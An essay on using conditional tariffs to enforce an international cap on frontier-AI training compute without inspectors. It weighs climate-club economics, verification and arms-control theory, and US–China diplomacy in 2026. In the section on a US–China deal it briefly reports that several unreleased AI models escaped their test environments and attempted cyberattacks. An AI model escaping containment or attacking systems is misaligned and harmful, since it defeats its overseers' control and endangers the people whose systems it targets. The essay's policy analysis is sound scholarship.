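# Conditional tariffs as a means of enforcing international AI agreements without inspectors

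## What a conditional tariff is and what an AI accord would require

A conditional tariff is an extra tax on imports that a government announces or schedules in advance, applies if a trading partner breaks a named condition, and removes once the partner meets the condition again. The government that threatens or imposes the tariff is the sender, the state whose conduct it wants to change is the target, and the event or finding that brings the tariff into force is the trigger. Governments have used similar trade penalties over matters that have little to do with trade, such as migration, drugs and weapons programmes.

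The accord considered here is an international agreement on frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI models of the day. It would cap the computing power used to train a model, require states to report that computing power, or both. The question is whether a conditional tariff could make states comply when no inspector may enter a data centre to check. No such accord exists yet, and no AI agreement backed by a tariff is known, so any lessons from the history of trade penalties apply to AI only by inference.

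### Who pays, and how the target feels it

When a shipment arrives, the customs service bills the importing firm, which is usually based in the country imposing the tariff. The target country's government does not pay, and neither, initially, do its exporters. Suppose an American retailer buys a small appliance from a Chinese factory for $100 and the United States adds a 25% surcharge. The retailer owes the US Treasury $25, which raises its total cost for the appliance to $125.

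The retailer can then charge its customers more or accept a thinner margin, and in both cases Americans bear the cost. It can also press the factory for a discount. The factory would have to cut its price to $80 to bring the retailer's cost back to $100, since 80 × 1.25 = 100. Or the retailer can buy from Vietnam instead, in which case the factory loses the order.

Only the discount and the lost order hurt the target. The damage is greatest when the exporter depends on the sender's market and buyers can easily switch suppliers. It is smaller when buyers have no other supplier, because then they pay nearly the whole surcharge. It is also smaller when the exporter can find new customers or send the goods through a third country, which economists call trade diversion.

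The surcharge may also miss the companies whose conduct the sender wants to change. The appliance factory trains no AI models, and a company that does may export very little that passes through customs. So the surcharge can affect AI policy only if the exporters' losses matter to the officials who decide what happens in the data centres.

### Threats, schedules, snapbacks, embargoes and export controls

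When officials threaten a surcharge, they announce that they will raise duties if the target does a certain thing. If the target does it, they still have to decide whether to go ahead, and the threat lapses if they do nothing. With a scheduled surcharge, the sender makes that decision beforehand by enacting the rate, the condition and the starting date. The duty then comes into force unless somebody stops it.

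A snapback requires an existing penalty that the sender has suspended in return for a commitment. If the target is found to have broken the commitment, the penalty returns without a new decision. The best-known case is the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which allowed United Nations sanctions to return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Even here, the penalty returns automatically only after someone has established that a breach took place.

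An embargo bans a trade outright, while a tariff lets buyers keep trading if they pay it. The sender can set a tariff at 5% or 50% to suit the offence, but can adjust an embargo only by choosing which goods it covers.

Export controls restrict what a country sells, whereas tariffs tax what it buys. The United States requires licences for advanced AI chips, and the most capable one China can buy under licence is Nvidia's second-tier H200, according to US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China responded to American tariffs in 2025 with its own export controls on rare earths, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The difference between export controls and tariffs matters a good deal for AI, because a chip control withholds what a state would need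 to break a cap on training, while a tariff on appliances leaves the chips in the target's data centres untouched.

### A cap on training compute and a duty to report it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. A cap forbids any single training run that uses more than a set number of FLOPs.

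*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed proposal for an AI accord from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants governments to halt the development of AI far smarter than humans. The accord would ban training above 10^24 FLOP. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers would need approval and have to accept monitoring. Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone could train freely.

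Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, so both of these 2025 models would have far exceeded the strict cap of 10^24 FLOP. They chose a low cap because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous. They also concede that, as algorithms improve, developers will be able to train more capable models within the same cap.

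A thousand Nvidia H100s, standard AI chips of the mid-2020s, could reach the cap of 10^24 FLOP in about a month. Each chip performs at most about 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training. In practice a developer might get 40% of that, or roughly 3.5 × 10^19 operations per chip per day, so reaching the cap would take about 29,000 chip-days.

Scher and colleagues would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 such chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. By the same arithmetic, 16 chips would need about five years to reach the cap but less than three weeks to reach 10^22 FLOP, so a small unmonitored cluster could still carry out a run that should have had approval.

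An accord could impose a duty to report without imposing any cap. A state might have to declare, by a fixed date each quarter, how many AI chips its companies hold, where the large data centres are, and which training runs passed a certain size. This duty would not limit anything by itself, but it would give other governments figures to compare with their other information.

Scher and colleagues assume that the parties to their agreement will distrust each other and fear each other's secret projects, so they do not rely on reports and penalties alone. Their draft gives inspectors continuing physical access to the chips, at least until engineers can build tamper-resistant monitoring into the hardware. It also provides for whistleblowers, tracking of chip sales and checks on power consumption. A conditional tariff would be an attempt to enforce their cap, or a looser one, without the inspectors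 they rely on most.

### Four ways to break the accord

A state can fall foul of such an accord in four ways:

1. It refuses to join. It never signs, or it signs and never ratifies, or it withdraws.
2. It fails to report. It has joined, the filing date passes, and no report arrives.
3. It reports falsely. The report arrives on time but leaves out a data centre, or understates the compute behind a training run.
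4. It trains in secret. A developer on its territory, with or without the government's knowledge, exceeds the cap and nobody announces it.

Refusing to join and failing to report are open breaches, which anyone can see because the list of parties and any missing reports are public. Refusing to join is a breach only in a loose sense, since a treaty binds only the states that accept it, but it is included here because the members could make it a trigger for tariffs. A state that announced a training run above the cap would also be in open breach, though it would have more or less left the accord by then.

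False reports and secret training are hidden breaches that someone has to discover. They often occur together, because a state that trains in secret is unlikely to list the secret run in any report it owes. The sender may miss a breach, or it may raise a false alarm by finding a compliant state in breach.

Many treaties assign the job of checking compliance to a verification body, which has agreed powers to inspect, collect data and report whether the parties comply. Without one, the government imposing the tariff relies on its own satellites, intercepted signals and other ways of watching from outside, which arms-control negotiators call national technical means. The same government then gathers the evidence, judges it and collects the duty, so other states, especially the target, have reason to doubt its verdict.

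The analysis of tariffs and AI below depends on the distinction between open and hidden breaches. A customs service could apply the surcharge to an open breach by checking the date and a list of names. For a hidden breach, someone must first judge facts that the target is trying to conceal, and even a firm tariff schedule does not help with that.

### Joining, signing and complying

Getting a state to join an accord and getting it to comply are different tasks, and a tariff that achieves one may do nothing for the other. Suppose the members put a 25% surcharge on imports from every country outside the accord and lift it on the day a country signs. A government that dislikes the surcharge has a strong reason to sign, but the pressure ends once it does. If the members want the tariff to affect what the government does afterwards, they also need a trigger tied to its conduct, and they will have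 trouble verifying the conduct that matters most.

Signing an accord can also change little about what a state does. Some states sign treaties and never change a law. Others comply from the first day without effort because they had no means of doing what the accord forbids. A country with no cluster able to reach 10^24 FLOP will stay under a cap of 10^24 FLOP with or without the threat of a tariff, so its compliance should not be credited to the tariff.

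Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by the United States and China to attract nearly every other state. They discuss economic sanctions mostly as a standard tool for getting the remaining states to join. Within the coalition, members rely on verification for assurance that nobody is running a secret project.

Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain perhaps six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, while a joint pause by the United States and China that bound no one else might gain a couple of years. Compliance by these two states therefore matters most, and each would have to enforce the tariff against the other.

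### Where the United States and China stood in late 2026

The United States and China held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes the Lima statement as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries up to that point, and adds that the Geneva channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington. Talks resumed after President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, when he and Xi agreed that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

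That dialogue began alongside the tariff negotiations. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reported in September that China's Commerce Ministry described the first session as part of the two countries' economic and trade consultations. At those talks, Bessent proposed that each side alert the other to AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he presented the idea as a communication channel, not a treaty, and that the Americans excluded chip export controls from the talks.

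Xi's state visit to Washington followed a few days later. Before the visit, Trump said on social media that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to Business Standard's *Trump to discuss AI with Xi* (2026). The summit nonetheless produced a regular AI dialogue and an incident channel. The leaders also agreed to keep working on tariff reductions for about $30 billion of goods and, as Fortune reported, extended their tariff truce by two months.

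The trade items were set out in some detail, covering American farm goods, wood and cosmetics on one side and Chinese toys, decorations and small appliances on the other, according to China Economic Review's *China, US agree to AI dialogue, tariff cuts* (2026). There was almost no detail on the AI items. Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define an "incident". Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, immediately warned that the dialogue must not drift towards global governance.

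A week after the summit, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety and announced a voluntary accord among the leaders of six large American technology companies, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported a softer tone in November, when Bessent told an audience in New York that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting of the year. Trump told NBC that they favoured "at least minimum guardrails" for AI but added that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Bessent described a slightly firmer agreement that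 no major military operation should start without human involvement.

As the two governments and the press described them up to 21 November, none of these announcements includes a limit on training compute, a duty to report it, a right of inspection or a penalty for breach. Two days before Shenzhen, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (EconoTimes, 2026) noted that the incident channel had no published staffing, no threshold for what counts as an incident and no stated duty after an alert. Washington was tightening its chip controls in the same week. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the tariff truce runs until 10 January 2027. AsiaOne expected a fourth meeting, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, to settle the truce's future and the final tariff cuts.

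Few breaches here would be visible enough to trigger a conditional tariff. If a government keeps quiet about an AI incident, the other side will know only if it learns of the incident some other way. A breach of the promise about military decisions would also be hard to detect, since an outsider can see a missile strike but not who or what decided on it. It would be easier to check whether a quarterly compute report arrived by its filing date, but neither government has publicly proposed one to the other.

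## The case for enforcing an AI accord through trade

An AI accord needs a way to respond to states that break it, and international law offers few. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, can refer violations to the UN Security Council. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) point out in *International Governance of Civilian AI* that this process is slow and contentious and has sometimes ended in military action. It would not work against the United States or China, the two states that matter most for AI, because each can veto Council resolutions.

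Governments can impose trade penalties without using military force or founding an organisation to collect the money, because every government already has a customs service and a tariff schedule. A government can raise duties under its own law and fit the penalty to the offence, with perhaps 2% for a compute report that arrives a month late and 25% for a refusal to file one.

There is some evidence that treaties work better when backed by trade measures. Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 review by Steven Hoffman and co-authors, who found that most international treaties had failed to produce their intended effects. The exceptions were treaties that govern trade and finance. This is only weak support for trade penalties, because a treaty about trade differs from a security treaty with a trade penalty attached. But Hoffman and co-authors also found that enforcement mechanisms were the only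 design choice with the potential to improve treaties in other fields, including security.

As of late 2026, Washington and Beijing already discuss AI alongside tariffs, so negotiators could in principle make the next round of tariff cuts depend on a quarterly compute report.

### Market access for certified countries

Trager and colleagues propose that states create an International AI Organization (IAIO), which would certify countries and leave individual companies to national regulators. To be certified, a country would need laws that meet an agreed minimum standard and a regulator able to enforce them. The standard might require a licence for any model trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, the threshold at which Scher and colleagues would ban training altogether. It might also require licences for data centres with more than about 1,000 high-end chips.

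Trager and colleagues propose that certified countries penalise uncertified ones by banning imports of goods "whose supply chains embody AI from non-IAIO-certified jurisdictions". Certified countries could also refuse to sell uncertified ones specialised chips and other inputs for AI. The proposal does not include a tariff on uncertified countries' ordinary exports.

How much trade the ban would stop depends on what counts as a product that embodies AI. Trager and colleagues describe one rule under which any AI involved in developing a product must come from a certified country. That rule would cover a toaster whose engineers had used an uncertified model to write the firmware, which a customs officer could not detect by inspecting the toaster. They accept that software is harder to control than physical goods. The report mentions existing schemes that track a product through its supply chain,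 such as the certification of sustainably harvested timber, but timber remains physically present in the product throughout, unlike AI used only in development.

A tariff on everything from the uncertified country would be cruder and much easier to run, because customs officers would need to know only the country of origin. But it might be harder to defend legally. Trager and colleagues argue that trade agreements allow governments to restrict AI products for safety reasons, provided the restriction is not arbitrary discrimination or disguised protectionism. A toy unrelated to AI poses no AI safety risk, so a government that taxed such toys to punish a country for a training run would probably have to rely on the exception for "essential security interests", which covers action that a state itself considers necessary.

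Aviation is the closest precedent for the scheme. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets safety standards, and the US Federal Aviation Administration separately investigates whether other countries meet them. If a country falls short, the United States can bar its airlines. After a Russian charter flight from Sharm el-Sheikh crashed in 2015, Britain independently stopped its flights to and from the airport. Governments can therefore share a standard and still impose their own penalties without waiting for an international body to act.

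Trager and colleagues also point to the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering and lists countries with weak controls. Between 2012 and 2022, the share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36% to 76%. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that it is inherently hard to assess whether less money was laundered. A country can publicly pass a law and set up an agency while the conduct they are supposed to stop continues undetected. An AI accord would face the same difficulty with secret training.

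The most useful idea in Trager and colleagues' scheme is to make enforcement a condition of certification. Members of an agreement would normally prefer that somebody else bear the cost of penalising an offender. Under the scheme, a country would have to write the import and export restrictions into its own law before it could get a certificate. The restrictions would then apply by default, and members wanting to spare an offender would have to organise a change in the international rules.

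A scheduled tariff could work the same way. Suppose twenty countries have each enacted a 10% surcharge on imports from any state missing from the list of certified countries. When a state loses its certificate, a government that does nothing will still collect the duty. But the arrangement depends on its largest markets, and Trager and colleagues warn that the departure of a few of them could set off a cascade of exits.

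Their scheme requires less inspection than the one Scher and colleagues propose. National regulators would examine the companies, and the IAIO would mainly audit the regulators, partly to keep trade secrets from foreigners. It would monitor companies directly for states that wanted this. The import ban would still depend on what the inspections found. The scheme also covers only civilian AI, so it would not apply to a secret run in a military laboratory.

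### A coalition that starts without the superpowers

Trager and colleagues hope to bring in the leading AI states early. A plan published in 2025 would instead begin with middle powers, meaning countries too small to compete at the frontier, which would form a coalition and press the United States and China to stop. The goal is to prevent anyone from building AI far smarter than humans. The plan argues that countries outside the race will otherwise have to attach themselves to one superpower and hope it respects their sovereignty after winning.

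The coalition would begin by stopping exports of AI-related hardware and software to countries outside it and restricting imports of their AI services. If a country went on to do more dangerous research outside an agreed system of verification, the penalties would rise from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. In the most extreme case, members could claim a right of self-defence. The listed steps do not include a tariff, although a rising surcharge would fit between the first export controls and an embargo.

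Members would publish the red lines in advance, along with the response to crossing each one, so that outsiders would know the consequences before deciding whether to cross. All members would respond together, so a superpower would have to spread any retaliation across the whole membership.

The agreement would take effect only once its signatories represented at least 20% of world GDP and 20% of world population. Until then, a government could sign without bearing the cost of sanctions too weak to matter or provoking a superpower to no purpose. On recent figures, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada, South Korea and Australia together easily pass the GDP threshold but have less than a tenth of the world's people, so they could not bring the agreement into force by themselves. The European Union and India together would just about meet both thresholds.

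As the coalition grew, an outsider would lose access to more markets and have more reason to join. The drafters hope that one superpower would eventually join to hurt the other, which would then be the last holdout against nearly every other country.

One critic objected that the United States would never let the coalition get that far. It could approach the members separately, offering one a trade deal and threatening to withdraw military protection from another, until they preferred to leave. The plan assumes that the members would share the burden of retaliation, but each government would face American pressure alone. China could also pressure members separately, using its own methods.

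One of the drafters conceded the point and said they had not had time to address it in the first version. The drafter suggested a very heavy penalty for any member that defects, but thought the coalition would hold only if its governments deeply believed in the danger, including permanent domination by one superpower. A government that expects the race to end with its own state dismantled would be hard to bribe, while superficial motives would be easy to break.

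The second half of that reply is better than the first. A heavy penalty for defection still needs members willing to impose it, and the superpower can pressure those members too. Strong conviction would solve the problem, but the coalition would then depend more on that conviction and less on the trade penalties. Writing the penalties into domestic law, as Trager and colleagues suggest, might help a little, since a government would have to repeal a statute in public before it could give way, but this would not stop a parliament that wanted to repeal the statute.

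The same critic doubted that trade could stop a superpower whose leaders thought superintelligence was two to five years away, because they would accept enormous losses for a chance at decisive advantage. The drafter called this reasonable and gave it as the reason for including self-defence. The drafter thought economic measures might still slow the superpowers' programmes and give the middle powers time to prepare a military deterrent.

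### Trade restrictions before sabotage

MIRI, the institute behind Scher and colleagues' draft, sees the United States and China as the coalition's founders and trade pressure as a tool for use on other countries. In an essay on countries that stay outside, it proposes banning imports of their AI services so that their companies cannot undercut competitors who pay for safety and monitoring. The coalition would also deny these countries AI chips, chipmaking equipment and other inputs. Countries that joined would get access to supervised computing clusters, and poor members would also get technical help and have part of their costs covered.

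Broader economic sanctions would follow if these inducements failed. Most countries with many advanced chips depend heavily on trade with the United States, China or both, so MIRI expects economic pressure from the two founders to influence them strongly. That seems plausible for a country such as the United Arab Emirates or Brazil, but the argument gives no reason to think that either founder could influence the other in the same way.

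If a state still moved towards superintelligence, the response would escalate from sanctions to cyberattacks on its AI projects and then to seizing or disabling its hardware. Under the treaty text, the forceful measures are a last resort. Except in emergencies, members should first try trade restrictions or sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. Trade penalties are attractive here mainly because a government without an economic response must either tolerate the breach or attack a data centre.

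MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world deals with states that pursue dangerous technology, but both are awkward for supporters of trade enforcement. As MIRI recounts, North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, built nuclear weapons and came under crippling sanctions, while other states repeatedly sabotaged Iran's programme. Sanctions punished North Korea but did not prevent it from building the weapons, and Iran's opponents did not think economic pressure was enough.

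The penalties depend on the draft's system of checks. Inspectors would have continuing access to the chips and could demand entry within 24 hours when a serious concern arose. A state that withdrew would have to spend twelve months helping to neutralise its chip clusters. Without inspectors, members could still impose sanctions but would know much less about when to use them.

### A deal that China would accept

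The proposals so far contain little on how to enforce a bargain between the two leading states. Goldstein and Salib (2026) address this problem in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*. They wrote in October 2026, after the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for slower development of frontier AI and several unreleased models had escaped from their test environments and attempted cyberattacks. They argue that China will not agree to a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must therefore be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal.

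The article subtitled *Trade Throttling for Pacing* should not count as a tariff proposal. "Trade" may well be a verb here, in which case the subtitle means giving up throttling in exchange for a slowdown. "Throttling" is also a much broader word than "tariff", since a government could throttle a rival's AI industry by withholding chips. Export controls of that kind are an alternative to tariffs as a way to apply pressure.

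Goldstein and Salib's premise about China still matters for tariffs. The more a country would give up by complying, the larger the penalty has to be, and China would give up a great deal under a cap that froze the American lead. A 10% surcharge might be enough to make China submit a quarterly report but far too small to make it accept second place. William Nordhaus makes this relation precise in his work on climate policy.

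### Nordhaus's climate club

The economist Nordhaus set out the idea of a climate club in the *American Economic Review* in 2015, while trying to explain why climate agreements keep failing. A country that cuts its emissions pays the whole cost but gets only a small part of the benefit, because the climate improves for everybody. Each country would therefore like the others to cut while it carries on as before, which economists call free-riding.

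His solution was a club whose members would have one obligation, to keep the price of carbon dioxide at or above an agreed level through a tax or a system of permits. They would put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members, including goods that caused hardly any emissions, because the tariff's purpose was to make countries join.

Nordhaus considered taxing imports according to the carbon released in making them. He rejected this as complicated and too weak, since much of a country's carbon comes from things it does not export, such as electricity for its own homes. AI presents much the same problem, because a country's frontier training may contribute almost nothing to the goods it exports. An import ban on AI products could therefore leave most of its economy unaffected, whereas a flat tariff would also cover unrelated goods such as toys.

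An example with invented numbers shows how the tariff changes a country's decision. In it, ten identical countries each sell $10 billion of goods a year to each of the others. Complying with the club's rule costs each country $1 billion a year more than it gains from its own compliance. Without a tariff, every country saves that $1 billion by staying out, so no club forms.

Now let members tax imports from outsiders, and suppose that an outsider loses three cents for every dollar of goods it sells to them. It then loses $0.3 billion a year for each member of the club. The outcome depends on how many countries start:

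- With three members, an outsider loses $0.9 billion, which is less than the $1 billion cost of joining, so it stays out. A member that left would face only two others and lose $0.6 billion, so it leaves. The club collapses.
- With five members, an outsider loses $1.5 billion and is better off joining. A member that left would face four others and lose $1.2 billion, so it stays. Each new member raises the price of staying out, and the last holdout would face a loss of $2.7 billion.

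The middle-power coalition relies on the same effect. Its 20% thresholds are meant to ensure that it starts with enough members to make outsiders want to join, although nobody has shown that 20% is the right number for AI.

If complying costs $3 billion instead of $1 billion, the club fails at every size, because even a country facing nine members loses only $2.7 billion by staying out. The members would need a higher tariff or a less demanding rule.

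Nordhaus tested the idea in a model that divided the world into 15 regions, varying the target price for carbon and trying tariffs of up to 10%. Without a tariff, he found no stable coalition that did more than the little each region would have done alone. With modest target prices, small tariffs produced a large, stable club. Higher target prices required higher tariffs, and at $100 a ton, the highest price he tried, even a 10% tariff did not bring in every region.

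Two of Nordhaus's assumptions make the club easier to sustain than an AI accord would be. In his model, members gain a little from the tariff because foreign suppliers cut their prices to keep the business, as the appliance factory might by dropping its price to $80. Members therefore have no reason to waive the tariff for an offender. He also wanted trade law changed so that outsiders could not retaliate, whereas China retaliated against American tariffs in 2025 with export controls on rare earths.

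The burden of complying would also fall unevenly in an AI club. Countries without a frontier cluster would give up nothing by joining, so a small tariff might bring in well over a hundred of them without stopping any training runs. The United States and China would give up the most, and their huge domestic markets would make a tariff easier to bear. Membership could therefore be large without including the two countries that matter most.

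### Joining is visible and training is not

Nordhaus's model deals with open breaches. A customs officer can see which countries have joined, and members' compliance is also fairly easy to observe, because a government that taxes carbon has to publish the rate and collect the money.

Training compute is much easier to hide than a tax. In the ten-country example, a state that signs and then trains in secret avoids the tariff and saves the $1 billion cost of complying. It does better than both an honest member and an honest outsider. Raising the tariff does not change that unless somebody can catch the cheating state and have it expelled.

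This is why the AI proposals all pair their trade measures with some means of checking compliance. Trager and colleagues rely on the IAIO, the middle-power plan on a verification system like MIRI's, and MIRI on inspectors. None of the three includes a tariff. A conditional tariff without inspectors would apply Nordhaus's penalty to conduct that the AI proposals would send someone to check.

Some of the middle-power coalition's trade measures could still work without inspectors. The coalition could use a public list of its members to restrict AI services from every country outside it, or to impose a flat tariff on those countries instead. The heavier penalties depend on someone establishing that a state has done prohibited research.

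## The case that tariffs cannot enforce limits on frontier AI

Enforcing an AI accord with tariffs faces two objections. The first is that nobody would know when to apply the tariff, and the second is that a government that wants frontier AI badly enough would pay it. Inspectors would answer only the first objection, because a government willing to pay could break the accord openly.

McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, raise both objections together. They argue that states would need deep access to each other's models, datasets and code to monitor a treaty, and that competing states are very unlikely to grant it. They add that states cheat when something threatens their security or prosperity. They conclude that the United States should accept no binding limits and should try to stay ahead. But they do not work through any cases of cheating, and the two objections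 have different weaknesses.

### Inspection before penalties

The argument for putting inspection first goes like this:

1. A tariff deters a breach only if the target expects the sender to discover it.
2. A state will not limit its own AI programme unless it can see that its rivals are limiting theirs.
3. Outsiders cannot see enough of a state's AI training without that state's help.
4. Therefore a tariff cannot enforce a limit on training unless inspectors, or something like them, come first.

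Premise 1 is nearly obvious for hidden breaches, since a customs service cannot penalise a training run nobody has noticed. It does not cover open breaches, which a tariff could still punish even if the rest of the argument is right.

Premise 2 concerns states that would be willing to comply. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a state that holds back alone may give its rivals a strategic advantage. They add that American and Chinese lawmakers both appear to have retreated from stricter domestic AI rules for fear of falling behind.

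If Beijing intends to obey a cap of 10^24 FLOP but cannot tell whether American companies are obeying it, it has a reason to start a secret training run as insurance. The power to put a tariff on American goods will not reassure Beijing, because it would first have to catch the Americans cheating. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, likewise hold that verification must back any such agreement, because some parties will see an advantage in cheating.

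Premise 3 is the most open to dispute. Scher and Thiergart would rather track AI chips through the supply chain than search for secret data centres, which may be hard to detect. Developers are also getting better at distributed training, in which several data centres work on one model. A state could therefore try to hide a large training run by splitting it among sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each. If those chips were H100s, one site could reach the 10^24 cap in about six days. Scher and Thiergart still think governments could verify many kinds of AI agreement, even at short notice, but only with some participation by the countries under scrutiny.

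Baker and colleagues describe six ways to verify an agreement, and most of them need the monitored state's cooperation. These include security features inside the chips, devices that tap the network between chips, sensors that measure power use, whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff. The sixth, national intelligence, is the one a government might manage alone. They call its effectiveness unclear and note that third parties would have trouble checking the findings. This would be awkward for a coalition, whose customs services might have to act on evidence that one spy agency refuses to show them. Baker and colleagues consider satellite images a less robust supplement.

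Baker and colleagues also mention a way to turn a hidden breach into an open one. If a state refuses to cooperate with verification, the other parties could presume that it has cheated, or the treaty could define the refusal itself as a breach. A tariff schedule for either rule would be easy to write. But somebody must first have the right to ask for access, so the scheme would again need inspectors. A state may also refuse for reasons unrelated to cheating.

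### Why an innocent state might refuse inspectors

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states rarely agree to limit their weapons because inspections can reveal too much. Fear of cheating is an incomplete explanation, they argue, because a state could prove its innocence by admitting inspectors. But a visit that establishes that a military base holds no banned missiles may also reveal how to attack it. Monitoring has to reveal enough to expose cheating, but not so much that the other side would rather exploit the information than keep the deal, and sometimes no level of access meets both conditions.

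Iraq is their starkest example. By 1996 it had suspended its weapons programmes, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended, and it kept obstructing inspectors. To verify compliance, the inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the Special Security Office, which was responsible for concealing the programmes. The same office protected Saddam, whom the United States was trying to have overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. A tariff triggered by refusing access would have penalised Iraq even though its programmes were suspended.

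One reason Britain resisted inspection between the world wars was that its stocks of some war materials had fallen dangerously low, and the Admiralty did not want other countries to find out. Yet the great powers limited large warships through the Washington and London naval treaties, which provided for no inspectors. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and spies could count the hulls. Limits on aircraft failed because a factory making civilian planes could quickly switch to bombers, and nobody could tell the two industries apart from outside.

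Coe and Vaynman express the difference in a model. In each period, a state that arms in secret succeeds with probability λ. If it has not yet succeeded, its rival detects the attempt with probability τ. Success reveals itself, so the chance of losing the deal is λ + τ(1 − λ). With λ at 10% and τ at 30%, that comes to 37%. Leaving aside the discount for time, a deal without inspectors can hold if

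[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

where S is the value that the deal creates, G is what the cheat gains from the new weapons compared with being caught and punished, and k is the cost of building them. Better outside monitoring raises the left side, while a more powerful weapon raises the right.

A tariff would increase what a state loses if it is caught cheating, so it could make up for somewhat weaker monitoring, but not for monitoring that finds nothing. The model also assumes that a newly armed state will reveal its success because it wants its rivals to know, which may not hold for AI. A state with a secretly trained AI model might prefer to use it quietly, for research or cyberattacks, and in the example its chance of losing the deal would then fall from 37% to 27%.

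AI training is more like building aircraft than building battleships, because a data centre training a forbidden model may look much the same from outside as one serving ordinary customers. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe the general dilemma of states that want to limit a technology's military uses without giving up valuable civilian ones. A data centre may also hold trade secrets, customers' data and military work, so its owner has good reasons to keep foreign inspectors out.

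An AI accord might therefore lack inspectors because neither Washington nor Beijing would admit them. Coe and Vaynman's theory implies that such an accord would hold only if each side could see enough from outside to tell whether the other was complying. Otherwise, the governments would refuse to sign, or would sign and have little reason to comply.

### Governments that would rather pay

The vital-interest argument grants the sender perfect information:

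1. A government gives way to a tariff only if the tariff would cost it more than obeying.
2. The American and Chinese governments regard frontier AI as vital to their security.
3. No tariff that a sender would keep up costs as much as giving up something vital.
4. Therefore either government would break a strict cap even if it were certain of being caught.

One version of this argument draws on William Norris, who studies economic statecraft at Texas A&M University. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student essay by Charlie Andrade that was runner-up for a prize, cites Norris's 2025 article *Security Externalities* and credits him with three conditions for successful economic pressure: asymmetry, inelasticity and proportionality.

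In the earlier *Typology of Security Externalities Memo*, Norris (2021) calls such pressure "transactional" because it seeks to change what a state does without changing its goals. The memo does not list the three conditions, so they are best read as Andrade's summary of Norris. The conclusion about US–China trade is Andrade's own.

Asymmetry means the sender needs the trade less than the target does. Andrade thinks the United States lacked this advantage. Several American chipmakers, including Intel and Qualcomm, earned more in China than at home, and China could retaliate by restricting rare earths.

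Inelasticity means that the target cannot replace what it loses. Andrade has in mind goods that the target buys, but the effect of a tariff depends on whether the target's exporters can find other customers. Andrade counts American importers' shift from China to Vietnam, Mexico and Taiwan as a failure. For a tariff meant as a punishment, that shift might be a partial success, because a Chinese factory that loses an order to a Vietnamese one has suffered the intended loss, unless it is sending its own goods through Vietnam. Andrade is judging whether trade policy pulled American companies out of China and disciplined Chinese industry, not whether it could make China keep an agreement.

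Proportionality is the most important condition here. The demand must be small enough for the target to accept, and Andrade writes that no amount of economic pain will make a state give up an interest it considers existential. In this account, China had to choose between indefinite American dominance in advanced technology and self-sufficiency, and it chose self-sufficiency. A training cap that preserved an American lead would present China with much the same choice.

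Andrade is nonetheless optimistic about an AI accord, because only about two dozen organisations work at the frontier in the two countries and both governments would suffer from a catastrophic failure. The essay recommends a channel for reporting incidents, shared standards for testing models and a few agreed red lines, relying on common interest to make them work. Its objections to tariffs don't rule out such an accord.

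Advance notice also gives a determined target time to prepare. Russia did this after 2014, according to *Sanctions and the Symphony of Power* (2024), the Global Research Institute's collection of papers on American sanctions. As the United States imposed successive financial sanctions, Russia reduced its dependence on the dollar, and by 2022 the threat of more sanctions had lost much of its force. Norris asks in the same collection whether announcing sanctions deters the target or merely helps it to blunt them. The same question applies to a scheduled tariff, since it is also announced in advance. The parallel is loose, however, because finding new customers for a country's factories is a different task from moving its reserves out of dollars.

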